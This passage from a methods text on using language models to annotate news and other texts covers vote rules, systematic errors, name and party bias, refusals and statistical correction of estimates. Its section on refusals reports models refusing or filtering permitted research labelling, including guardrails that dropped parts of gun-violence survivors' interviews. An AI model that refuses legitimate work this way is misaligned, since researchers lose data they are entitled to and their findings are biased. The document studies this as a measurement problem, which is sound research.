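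Zhao and Wang argue that varying the prompts and examples makes errors independent, so they cancel out in the vote. The flat curve after 45 passes suggests that the errors are not independent. If most were, the vote would have removed nearly all of them, but the score for relations was still only 0.370 after 180 passes. Some of the remaining errors may come from the strict scoring, which requires the complete relation to match exactly.

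Combining more passes also makes the result more stable. When Zhao and Wang drew different sets of passes at random, the score's standard deviation fell from 0.016 with 3 passes to 0.006 with 45. This helps a team that wants a rerun to give nearly the same dataset, even if the dataset is no more accurate.

Using a model to merge the lists from repeated runs can lose relevant items that a plain union would keep. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026) reports a small follow-up test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 selected relevant items from one person's work messages five times. When the same model merged the five selections, recall was 0.073 lower than with the plain union, because the merging step dropped relevant items that only one run had found. A merging prompt tuned for recall narrowed the gap to 0.002.

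The union was certain to match or beat the merging step on recall, because a step that selects from five lists can't find anything the lists don't contain. The test does show that an extra model call can do harm, and the union doesn't need one. But the reason to add a merging step is to improve precision, which a comparison of recall doesn't measure.

Yang and colleagues had three models read each paper in their survey of papers on text generation. They decided yes-or-no questions, such as whether the researchers had used human evaluation, by majority vote. For lists, such as the datasets in a paper, they took the union of the models' answers, and a fourth model then checked each entry against the full text, removing wrong items and adding missing ones. The union suits lists because a later step can remove a few false entries, whereas disagreement on a yes-or-no question has to be settled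 at once.

Averaged over the four questions, the vote matched the human labels for 82% of answers, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The fourth model's check raised agreement to 84%. With 110 papers, these differences could easily be chance.

A second pass can also build on the first instead of repeating it. The extraction software in *post-graph-rag* (2026) gives the model its own first list and prompts it for only the missing items, which takes one more call per passage. Because the prompt has changed, this can turn up items that identical reruns would keep missing. The new prompt also implies that something is missing, which may lead to false positives, so the added items need their own precision check.

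When the extracted fact is a number, voting may not produce a winner. Camuffo and colleagues recommend taking the median, or an average that leaves out extreme values. If three runs return 4, 4 and 40 deaths, the median is 4 and the ordinary average is 16.

### Repeating one model or adding others

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs changes few labels when the model is very stable. In Megahed and colleagues' study of financial news, models typically gave the same label in all five runs for 90% to 98% of articles. On the rest, one or two of the five runs differed from the majority, so a single run had a 20% to 40% chance of doing so. A vote over five runs would therefore change about 0.4% to 4% of the labels from a single run, at five times the cost.

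Adding a different model produces more disagreement than rerunning the same one, for the same money. Gun reran one of his four models on 500 reports, and its answer changed for 2.8%. The same model differed from the other three on an average of 5.3%. The gap is uncertain (interval 0.6 to 4.4 points), but it suggests that rerunning a model reveals only about half as much disagreement as adding another.

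His data also show a case where the union beats the majority. After weighting, all four models agreed in flagging about 18% of the reports and split on another 11%. Stronger models read 60 of the split reports in full and found that 48 stated a limit. Accepting any report that at least one model flagged would give a recall of about 88% and a precision of about 92%. No single model's recall could exceed about 80%, because each flagged at most 25% of the reports and about 31% stated a limit. A lone positive vote was usually right here, but a team can learn this only by reading some of the split cases. The reference labels come mostly from models, so these figures are approximate.

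However, different models also share errors. In a separate test, Gun compared twelve models with a reference reader on 500 documents. If the models' errors were independent, two models that each differ from the reader on 10% of documents would both differ on 1%. The overlap was typically about 5.5 times the level expected under independence. Some of this overlap came from the reader's own mistakes, but correcting the seven that Gun identified didn't reduce it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a panel of the best models may be less diverse than it looks.

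Evidence is mixed on whether a vote across models beats the best single model. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the majority vote of eleven models agreed with people on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote. A simple vote also gives the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

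Combining more models doesn't necessarily help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on harmful social media posts about American elections, reports that combining models generally improved agreement with crowd workers' labels, particularly when the models came from different families, but that five models did slightly worse than three.

Reasoning models may gain less from voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. This matters for extraction and for codebooks with many categories, but not for yes-or-no labels, which have only one wrong answer. Althoubi also tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighted vote, and none beat a plain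 majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

Rewording the prompt between runs is another way to vary the errors. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* reports that average consistency reached 0.95 with a vote across ten reworded prompts and then levelled off. The paper cautions that more consistent labels are not necessarily more correct.

Teams also need a rule for ties, which arise when replies are unusable or there are more than two categories. Na and Kim keep the label of the model that comes first in a fixed order, and Megahed and colleagues pick one of the tied labels at random. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) resolves ties alphabetically, which would always favour "no" on a yes-or-no question. Any of these rules is tolerable if ties are rare and the researchers report which one they used.

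### Choosing a rule

A team can estimate how each rule would perform by running the model three times on the gold set and counting how many runs find each relevant text. In the 1,000-article example, all three runs would find about 72 of the 100 relevant articles, only one or two would find another 15, and none would find the other 12 or 13. Combining runs can change the result only for the articles found in one or two runs. The same count for the irrelevant texts shows how many false positives the union would add. This takes only two extra calls per gold text, so it makes sense to do it before paying for three runs on the whole collection.

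The union suits studies in which a missed item does more harm than a false positive and a later step removes false positives with little effort. Examples are a search for rare events whose results people will read anyway, or a list of names that the team will check against a register. Two or three runs are usually enough. Using the union with a prompt that favors recall can produce many false positives, so a team should first estimate how much it will have to read.

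Majority vote suits studies that count labels directly, with no later filter, when many false positives appear in only some runs. It also makes a rerun more likely to reproduce the dataset. It is the wrong remedy for low recall, which it can make worse.

Human review suits small collections and datasets in which individual records matter, such as a list of attacks. At the example's rate of 39 disagreements per 1,000 articles, someone would have to read about 2,000 articles in a collection of 50,000. A team that can't do that might do better to use the majority label and spend the time on a larger gold set, which also covers articles on which every run agrees.

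The combining rule is part of the annotation method, so the team should choose it on the tuning texts and score the combined labels once on the held-out set. Zhao and Wang kept a simple majority, 91 of 180 votes, and scored 0.521, though they would have scored 0.529 if they had required 100 votes. Choosing 100 because it did best on those documents would have repeated the winner's curse.

If nearly all the misses in the gold set are texts that no run found, none of the three rules will help much, and the team has to find out what those texts have in common.

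## Systematic errors that repetition does not remove

An error is systematic if its probability depends on what the text says or whom it names. Texts that a model gets wrong in every run often share a feature, such as an unusual argument, a language other than English or a famous name. Running the model again rarely corrects these errors, because the feature is still in the text.

Average accuracy can hide systematic errors. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 articles by whether a company takes a position on immigration. A tenth of the articles contain such a position, and the share is the same for well-known and little-known companies.

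| | Articles | Real positions | Found | False positives | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known companies | 800 | 80 | 76 | 8 | 95% | 98.5% |
| Little-known companies | 200 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 93.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 84 | 10 | 84% | 97.4% |

The model misses most positions taken by little-known companies, even though the bottom row looks good. It marks 10.5% of the articles about well-known companies as containing a position, but only 5% of the others. A researcher would therefore report that well-known companies speak out about twice as often, when both groups actually do so equally often.

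Researchers can look for such errors by scoring the model separately for each group that the study compares. This takes more gold labels. Twenty relevant texts per group are enough to tell a recall of 95% from one of 40%, but researchers need about 250 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 85% and 75%. It makes sense to pick a few groups in advance and oversample the small ones.

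### Errors that differ by class

The simplest way to group texts is by their gold label. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters) label public collections of tweets and measured two error rates. The false benign rate is the share of harmful tweets labeled harmless, or 1 minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless tweets labeled harmful.

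| Task | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr's estimate of how common hate speech is was exactly right, at 43.0%, even though it mislabelled more than a quarter of the 500 tweets. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly marked about 68 others as hateful, so the errors cancelled out. A researcher who compared only the totals would not have noticed them. The match also depends on the share of tweets that are hateful. If only 10% of a collection were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%.

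In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, all three models underestimated the share opposed to it. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and Mistral and the third model 43.9% each. The models labelled too many tweets "none". Kotte tried three other prompts, but none brought any model's estimate close to 67.5%. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%, and one that allowed brief reasoning raised it to 53.9%.

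Kotte attributes these patterns to social-desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that people would approve of. That explanation is hard to test, because Kotte counts both reluctance and eagerness to call tweets hateful as signs of the bias. The models' neutral labels may have a simpler cause, such as tweets that imply a position without stating it. The error rates are informative whatever the cause, but these models are small and old, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

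Stronger models still make errors that are specific to one class, and some of these errors get worse. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) tested eight models on sentences from election manifestos, which trained coders had sorted into 56 categories. Every model's most frequent confusion was labeling support for an anti-growth economy as environmental protection. The table compares a cheap and a stronger model from each provider on the same 30,000 sentences.

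| Models | Accuracy over all categories | Anti-growth sentences labelled environmental protection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1%, 44.1% | 50.6%, 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.9%, 48.4% | 45.5%, 64.2% |
| Qwen Flash, Qwen3.8 Max | 30.7%, 41.3% | 37.7%, 60.2% |
| Mistral Small 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 21.0%, 30.9% | 40.2%, 39.7% |

With three of the four providers, a team that switched to a stronger model for its higher average would have mislabelled more of the anti-growth sentences. The prompt gave little more than the categories' titles, a few rules and eight examples, and a call for less growth to protect nature fits the titles of both categories. A fuller definition might help. A table of gold labels against model labels shows this kind of confusion and needs no extra coding.

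### Labels that are true but not in the text

Many variables in content analysis record what a text says rather than what is true. A study of how newspapers introduce politicians might record whether an article states each person's occupation. If an article mentions Angela Merkel without saying what she does, the correct entry is "not stated", even though the label "politician" is true of her.

A label can also be right for the text but false of the real person. If a story describes a plumber who shares Angela Merkel's name, "plumber" is the correct label, although the former chancellor was not a plumber.

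Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether the name in a text affects the labels models assign. They took 995 people with very widely read English Wikipedia pages and gave each up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one unrelated synthetic name. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted each name into the same text, so any difference between the labels had to come from the name.

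In October 2026, Wang and Song had Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna label the occupation, country, age bracket and gender of people in texts that used famous names. The models had to use only what the text "states or clearly implies", and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise. Some texts contradicted what the models knew about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out the facts and said only that the person had joined a community choir. In a separate test, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous names.

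No model chose a label based on remembered facts about a famous person when the text contradicted those facts. When the text didn't give the person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from its training data.

| Attribute | Remembered labels, famous minus synthetic names | Labels given for famous names | Of these, true of the famous person |
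|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 points | 167 | 163 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 points | 125 | 124 |
| Country | 6.8 points | 67 | 67 |

The model labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer on the basis of a text about long walks and a vegetable garden. Control names that shared only a first name or surname with the original produced no remembered labels, and names one edit away produced them about 1% of the time. The model also filled in more from memory for people with lasting fame. The excess for occupation was 30.7 points for people who had drawn steady attention over the year and 7.3 points for those who had drawn attention in a single month.

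None of the 359 labels in the table had any support in the text, but 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person. A researcher who checked them against Wikipedia or a register would therefore conclude that the model was nearly perfect. Human gold labels may not expose the problem, because coders also recognize people such as Sheryl Crow. A random validation sample will also contain few texts that name a famous person but omit the fact being labeled.

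Human coders might also have labelled Sheryl Crow a singer from her name alone. Wang and Song didn't have human coders do the task, and their prompt didn't specify whether a name counts as evidence. A codebook should specify this. But a model that fills gaps only for people it recognises gives famous people fuller records than obscure ones, even when the articles contain equally little information about both. If a study needs people's real occupations, looking everyone up in a register is better, because the same method applies to everyone and can take the article's date into account.

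When Wang and Song added a warning to the prompt that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project", the excess for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. A promised bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29.3. Researchers who add such lines to encourage careful work may lead the model to guess more often.

Two changes reduced the excess to zero for all three attributes. One was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure, plus the instruction to "label only what the text says about this person". The other was name masking, which replaces each name with a placeholder such as [PERSON].

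On texts that stated the person's gender, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model declined to answer more often. Masking raised accuracy to 100% on the same texts, because the pronouns remained and the name could no longer mislead the model. In a text without pronouns, however, masking removes the first name, which may be the only clue to gender. Masking is also useless for studies that need to know who the person is, and it depends on a program that finds every name. In real news, a phrase like "the former chancellor" would still identify the person.

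Masking names works as a test even when it is unsuitable for the final dataset. A team can label a sample with and without names and count the labels that change. In Wang and Song's data, this test flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's items and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the texts that did contain the answer.

The evidence is limited because the texts were short and artificial, each prompt ran once, and only one of the three models filled in missing facts. Gemini did not, but when Wang and Song asked it for a leadership score from 1 to 10 based on a nearly empty applicant note, a famous name raised its average by 0.28 from a baseline of 1.08. News articles usually state a main character's job, so missing information may be rarer for occupation than for age or party.

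A team can measure the problem on its own data by taking articles that contain a corporate position, deleting every sentence and headline that reveals it, and sending the edited articles to the model again. The correct label is now "no", so the team doesn't need to code them again. If the model still answers "yes" for Disney but not for an obscure firm, it is probably relying on Disney's reputation.

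### Party names

Party labels can shift a judgment in a similar way. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an experiment that two political scientists had run with human coders. Four models, all now old, labelled 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The models labelled each statement once without a party name and once with the name of each of four parties, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

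Compared with an otherwise identical version that named no party, naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was mostly above 0.8 and close to 1 for the two Llama models. The party effects remained when they used the majority label from the ten runs.

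The human coders in the original experiment also reacted to party names, but only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the effects were larger for LLMs, but that comparison depends on the statistical model. With a model that accounts for differences between statements, the effect of naming the Greens is 45.6 points for the LLMs and 22 for the human coders. With the more cautious version, the effect for the LLMs is 13.9 points. The 45.6-point estimate probably describes a borderline statement, where a small influence can change the category.

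A party's name, like a famous name, may be legitimate evidence for a label, since a vague phrase can mean different things from different parties. But using the name is a serious problem if the study is meant to measure how parties differ. The labels would then partly reflect the model's existing associations with each party, and the differences would look larger than the wording justifies.

Researchers can test whether names affect a model's labels by swapping them, because two copies of a text that differ only in the name should get the same label. The test needs no gold labels, and with 200 texts and five versions of each, it takes 1,000 requests. The texts have to remain plausible after the swap, so a pledge that only one party could have made is a poor choice.

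Models can also treat a text's tone as a cue to its ideology. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, a 2026 comparison of human and model labels for political news, reports that people and models linked sentiment to ideology in the same direction on the clearly partisan topics. In one cluster of articles, models without extra training also showed a link that the human labels did not. The paper suggests that these models were reacting to surface cues in election coverage. Training them on human labels reduced the gap but did not close it. Balanced articles with a harsh tone are therefore worth checking separately.

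### Languages other than English

About 75% of the studies in the literature review in *Large Language Model Hacking* used only English text, so a good published score often reflects performance on English alone. Li and Fang's manifestos cover 32 languages, and the pooled results are reassuring. Three of the four cheap models were 0.1 to 1.3 points more accurate on the other languages combined than on English, while Mistral Small was 3.0 points less accurate.

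Accuracy was lower for Greek than for English, a difference the pooled figure does not show. GPT-5.4-nano chose the right category for 33.5% of the English sentences and 19.9% of the Greek ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the stronger models, scored 45.2% in English and 32.6% in Greek.

The 56 categories belong to seven broad domains, and Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right domain slightly more often in Greek (62.6%) than in English (61.9%), so poor understanding of Greek is probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy on Greek sentences. All the Greek sentences come from 13 manifestos in one country, and the gap may reflect the mix of topics or the way the Greek coders applied the scheme. Li and Fang warn against treating these differences as effects of language. Whatever the cause, a comparison of Greek parties with others would rest on less accurate labels for the Greek parties.

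Models can also mark too many items, and the excess can differ between languages. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), which covers entity extraction, people marked 682 entities in one English dataset and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, apparently because it included general references to organisations. On datasets that contain the same sentences in several languages, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite marked 30% to 90% more entities than people did. If the excess were 30% in one language and 90% in another, the press in the second language would seem to name 46% more entities even if the articles had the same content.

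Translating everything into English is a common remedy that sometimes works. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish news comments, GPT-5 did best on English translations, some of them corrected by hand. The study warns that machine translation of Luxembourgish can shift subtle signs of a commenter's stance.

Translated articles are a weaker test than articles originally written in each language. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) trained a model on English articles to detect economic policy uncertainty, then tested it on translations of such articles. Performance was highest for English and Spanish and lowest for languages such as Tigrinya and Khmer. The model's scores also shifted between languages, so the researchers had to reset the cut-off for a positive label in each. They acknowledge that translated English journalism cannot show whether the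 model captures how a country's own press writes about uncertainty.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, makes the same point about categories, which a translated test set keeps from the original language. The right check is a gold sample of articles originally written in each language, coded by people who read that language well.

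### Refusals and content filters

A model sometimes returns no label because it refuses, answers "unknown", or triggers the provider's content filter. These missing labels bias the results if they are more common for some kinds of text than others.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 articles about protests describe violence. The model refuses to label 20% of the violent ones and 1% of the peaceful ones, and labels all the rest correctly. This drops only 67 articles, but the share that describe violence falls from 30% to 240/933, or 25.7%.

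Accuracy scores usually leave out texts without a label, so they don't reflect this. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, separate three measures:

Coverage = labelled texts / all texts

Conditional accuracy = correct labels / labelled texts

Total accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy

Researchers asked models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with what the voters had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of the voters and was right for 89.3% of those, so it labelled 45.1% of all the voters correctly. Its accuracy on the voters it labelled was high partly because it left out hard names. On the same voters, an older program trained on voter files was right 90.0% of the time.

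Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters without a label, compared with 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. It also answered "unknown" more often for older Black voters than for younger ones. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. Of the 6 extra years, 4.4 arose because the unlabeled voters were left out, and would have remained even if every label Haiku gave had been correct.

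When asked to infer voters' race from their names, Haiku gave the same answers for all 200 names that the researchers repeated, so a second run would have revealed nothing. Small changes to the request mattered much more. Adding the voter's county cut coverage to 31%, and one wording led Haiku to refuse 99% of names. Refusals should be much rarer in most work with news, because inferring race from a name is unusually sensitive.

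A model's guardrails, its built-in limits on sensitive content, can cause a study to lose important material. For *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They report that the guardrails led to "substantial narrative erasure", meaning that parts of the men's accounts dropped out of the analysis.

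Failures can be concentrated on one topic even when the overall failure rate is low. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which tested models on factual questions, only 95 of 37,500 requests failed, but 67 of those failures were on questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. All 67 came from two Mistral models, and the cause is unclear.

Refusals are sometimes harmless. Desai and colleagues mention one paper in which refusals seemed to mark texts with no clear signal, and another in which removing them did not change the results. Researchers can check whether refusals matter by reporting coverage for each group and calculating how much the missing texts could change the result. In the protest example, the share of violent protests is between 24.0%, if none of the 67 dropped articles describes violence, and 30.7%, if all of them do. With only 67 articles, it is easier to have someone read and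 code them.

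## How annotation errors change a study's findings

Suppose a study compares two newspapers, the Herald and the Courier, and 10% of each paper's immigration articles contain a corporate position. A model finds 90% of these articles in the Herald and 70% in the Courier, with no false positives. The dataset then shows a rate of 9% for the Herald and 7% for the Courier, although the true rates are equal.

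Annotating more articles can make a false difference caused by annotation errors more convincing. A two-point gap between newspapers could be chance with 1,000 articles from each (p = 0.10), but with 5,000 from each, p is below 0.001 and the false difference looks well established.

The size of the distortion follows from the two error rates in each group:

Measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

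The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant texts that the model wrongly marks as relevant. If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference times (recall − false positive rate). With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, true shares of 10% and 6% come out as 12.5% and 9.5%, so a gap of 4 points shrinks to 3. Equal error rates can hide a real difference but can't create one, while unequal rates can create a difference or reverse one. For example, with recalls of 70% and 90% and no false positives, true shares of 10% and 8% come out as 7.0% and 7.2%.

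A more accurate annotator can distort a study's findings more than a less accurate one if its errors are systematic. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a simulation in which the true effect of a treatment is 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of about 0.62. Two annotators with higher accuracy but systematic errors distorted the effect more, and in one case a drug looked safer than it was. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

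Similar problems arise when the label is the explanatory variable. Fang and colleagues simulated the relationship between how specific a student's goal is and how well the student performs, with a true slope of 0.50. Random noise in the specificity scores cut the estimated slope to 0.29. Adding one point to every score instead gave a slope of 0.49, because a constant error doesn't change comparisons between texts.

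### 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often annotation errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models redo 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, producing 13 million labels, and used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compares how common a category is in two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, then checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

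| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

False differences are measured as a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, while missed and reversed differences are measured as shares of the hypotheses for which they do. The overall risk gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so GPT-4o's risk is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%, the lowest of all the models. The smallest Llama did barely better than labels assigned at random.

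The share of published findings that are wrong depends on which hypotheses researchers test, so it may differ from 31%. The 31% also counts a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion. The risk is highest in such borderline cases, where the share of false differences was close to 70%, but conclusions also changed when the human labels gave a p-value far from 0.05. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was within 10% of the true one in only 2.7% of cases.

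A good F1 score didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. For several models and tasks, the risk of a wrong conclusion was higher than random errors would produce at the same F1, which suggests that many of the errors were systematic. High agreement among the human annotators didn't predict a low risk either.

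The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so a real collection contains harder texts than their test did.

### How rewording a prompt can produce a finding

In another invented study, a researcher compares 1,000 articles from each of two newspapers. With one prompt, the model marks 90 articles in the first paper and 75 in the second, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.22). After the researcher rewords the prompt, the model marks 95 and 68, and the difference becomes significant (p = 0.03). The two prompts produce the same label for 99.4% of the articles, and either wording would look reasonable in a paper's appendix.

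A researcher who tries a few prompts and stops when the results "make sense" will tend to stop at one that gives a statistically significant result, even without intending to.

Baumann and colleagues tested how often a researcher could get a false result by choosing the model and prompt. They ran at least five prompts per task, some of them paraphrases, with each of 18 models. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination gave a significant difference in the opposite direction. In their abstract, they attribute the ability to produce such results to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the 94.4% also requires the freedom to switch among 18 models, several of them very weak. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%,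 which is still alarming and is more relevant to researchers who would have to defend their choice of model.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found the same instability in economics. They had five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company, then related the labels to the company's share returns. The direction and size of the relationship changed with the model and the prompt. The same thing happened when they related the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress to facts about each bill's sponsor.

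Preregistration, which means publishing the planned model, prompt and test before seeing any results, prevents researchers from choosing them afterwards. Baumann and colleagues also recommend reporting the results for every combination tried. Neither step makes the labels more accurate, so a preregistered prompt that misses more articles in the Courier than in the Herald will still produce a false difference between the newspapers.

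### Correcting the estimate with hand-coded texts

Researchers can correct a study's estimate without correcting each label. They hand-code a random sample, measure the error in the model's average for that sample, and subtract it from the model's average for the whole collection. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this method. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

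Corrected share = model's share in the whole collection + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose the model marks 18% of 10,000 articles. In a random sample of 500, it marks 90 articles and the human coders mark 70. The model has 30 false positives and 10 false negatives.

Corrected share = 0.18 + (70 − 90) / 500 = 0.14

The margin of error has one part for the sample and one for the whole collection:

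Margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (human − model) / 500 + variance of model labels / 10,000)

With 40 mismatches, the human-minus-model differences have a variance of 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The model's labels have a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476.

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.0784 / 500 + 0.1476 / 10,000) = 0.026

The corrected estimate is 14%, plus or minus 2.6 points. The hand labels alone also give 14%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 500), or 3.0 points.

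Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they exist would remove 30 false positives and add 10 missed articles. The estimate would fall only from 18% to 17.8%, because the other 9,500 articles would keep all their errors.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, applies the correction to each text. In its simplest form, each article that nobody hand-coded keeps the model's label, and each hand-coded article gets this value:

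Adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being hand-coded

The sampling probability here is 500/10,000, or 0.05. A false negative gets an adjusted label of 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, and a false positive gets 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. These values make no sense for a single article, but each mismatch represents about 20 articles, and the average over the collection is again 14%. Researchers can then use the adjusted labels as the outcome in an ordinary regression. If they oversampled a rare category, they use each article's own sampling probability in the formula. The full method also replaces the model's label with a separate program's prediction of the human label, and that program is trained on the hand-coded texts.

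### Why the gain is modest

In the example, about 90% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 hand-coded articles. Running the model on a million articles instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin of error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 700 hand labels, so the model's 10,000 labels have saved the team from hand-coding about 200 more articles.

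A better model would help much more. If the sample had 10 mismatches (5 false positives and 5 false negatives) instead of 40, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

The simple correction can also give a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone, which often happens with rare categories. Conway and colleagues' first prompt for corporate stances produced 54 false alarms in 545 test articles. If those articles were a random sample, the hand labels alone would estimate the share of stances with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. The corrected estimate would have a margin of at least 2.6 points, because the false alarms add more noise than the model's labels remove.

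*PPI++* (2023) solves most of this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the model's labels count:

Corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the whole collection − model's share in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original correction, and a λ of 0 uses only the hand labels. The software picks the value that makes the interval narrowest. In the example with 10,000 articles, the best λ is about 0.61, which reduces the margin to 2.2 points, the same as about 960 hand labels would give. For Conway and colleagues' prompt, tuning would bring the margin down to about 1.9 points, so even that noisy prompt would add some precision.

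Tuning has a small drawback, because the software has to estimate λ from the same few hand labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the tuned method beats hand labels alone only if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with the human labels. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 hand labels and 0.04 for 500. Yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed, but the correlation in the example is 0.71, far above these values. The larger limitation is that a weak correlation helps little. At 0.3, the interval is only about 5% narrower than with hand labels alone.

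These formulas are most useful before coding starts. To get a margin of 1.5 points in the example, a team would need about 2,060 hand labels without the model and about 1,120 with the tuned correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) introduces an R package for this kind of planning and warns that researchers who count the model's labels as if they were human ones will hand-code too few texts.

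Researchers may also get more precise estimates from the same hand labels by keeping the model's probabilities. An article with a 55% predicted probability of being relevant then counts as 0.55 instead of 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can materially affect the precision of the corrected regression.

### What the correction assumes

The main strength of this correction is that it requires no assumptions about the model. The corrected estimate is right on average whichever way the labels are biased, but the hand-coded sample must meet certain conditions.

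The sample has to be random, and every text needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a team that hand-codes only the articles the model accepted can't use the correction. A sample from 2019 can't correct labels for 2025, since the model may make different mistakes on newer articles. The correction also covers only the collection the team sampled, so it doesn't account for articles that a keyword search never returned.

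Methods that correct for a model's annotation errors treat the human labels as the truth. If the coders overlook a third of the relevant articles, the corrected estimate will be too low by a third, and its narrow confidence interval will not reflect that error.

The original method also requires that the model's labels don't depend on the hand-coded sample. That sample therefore can't include texts used for tuning, because the model makes unusually few errors on them and the correction would be too small.

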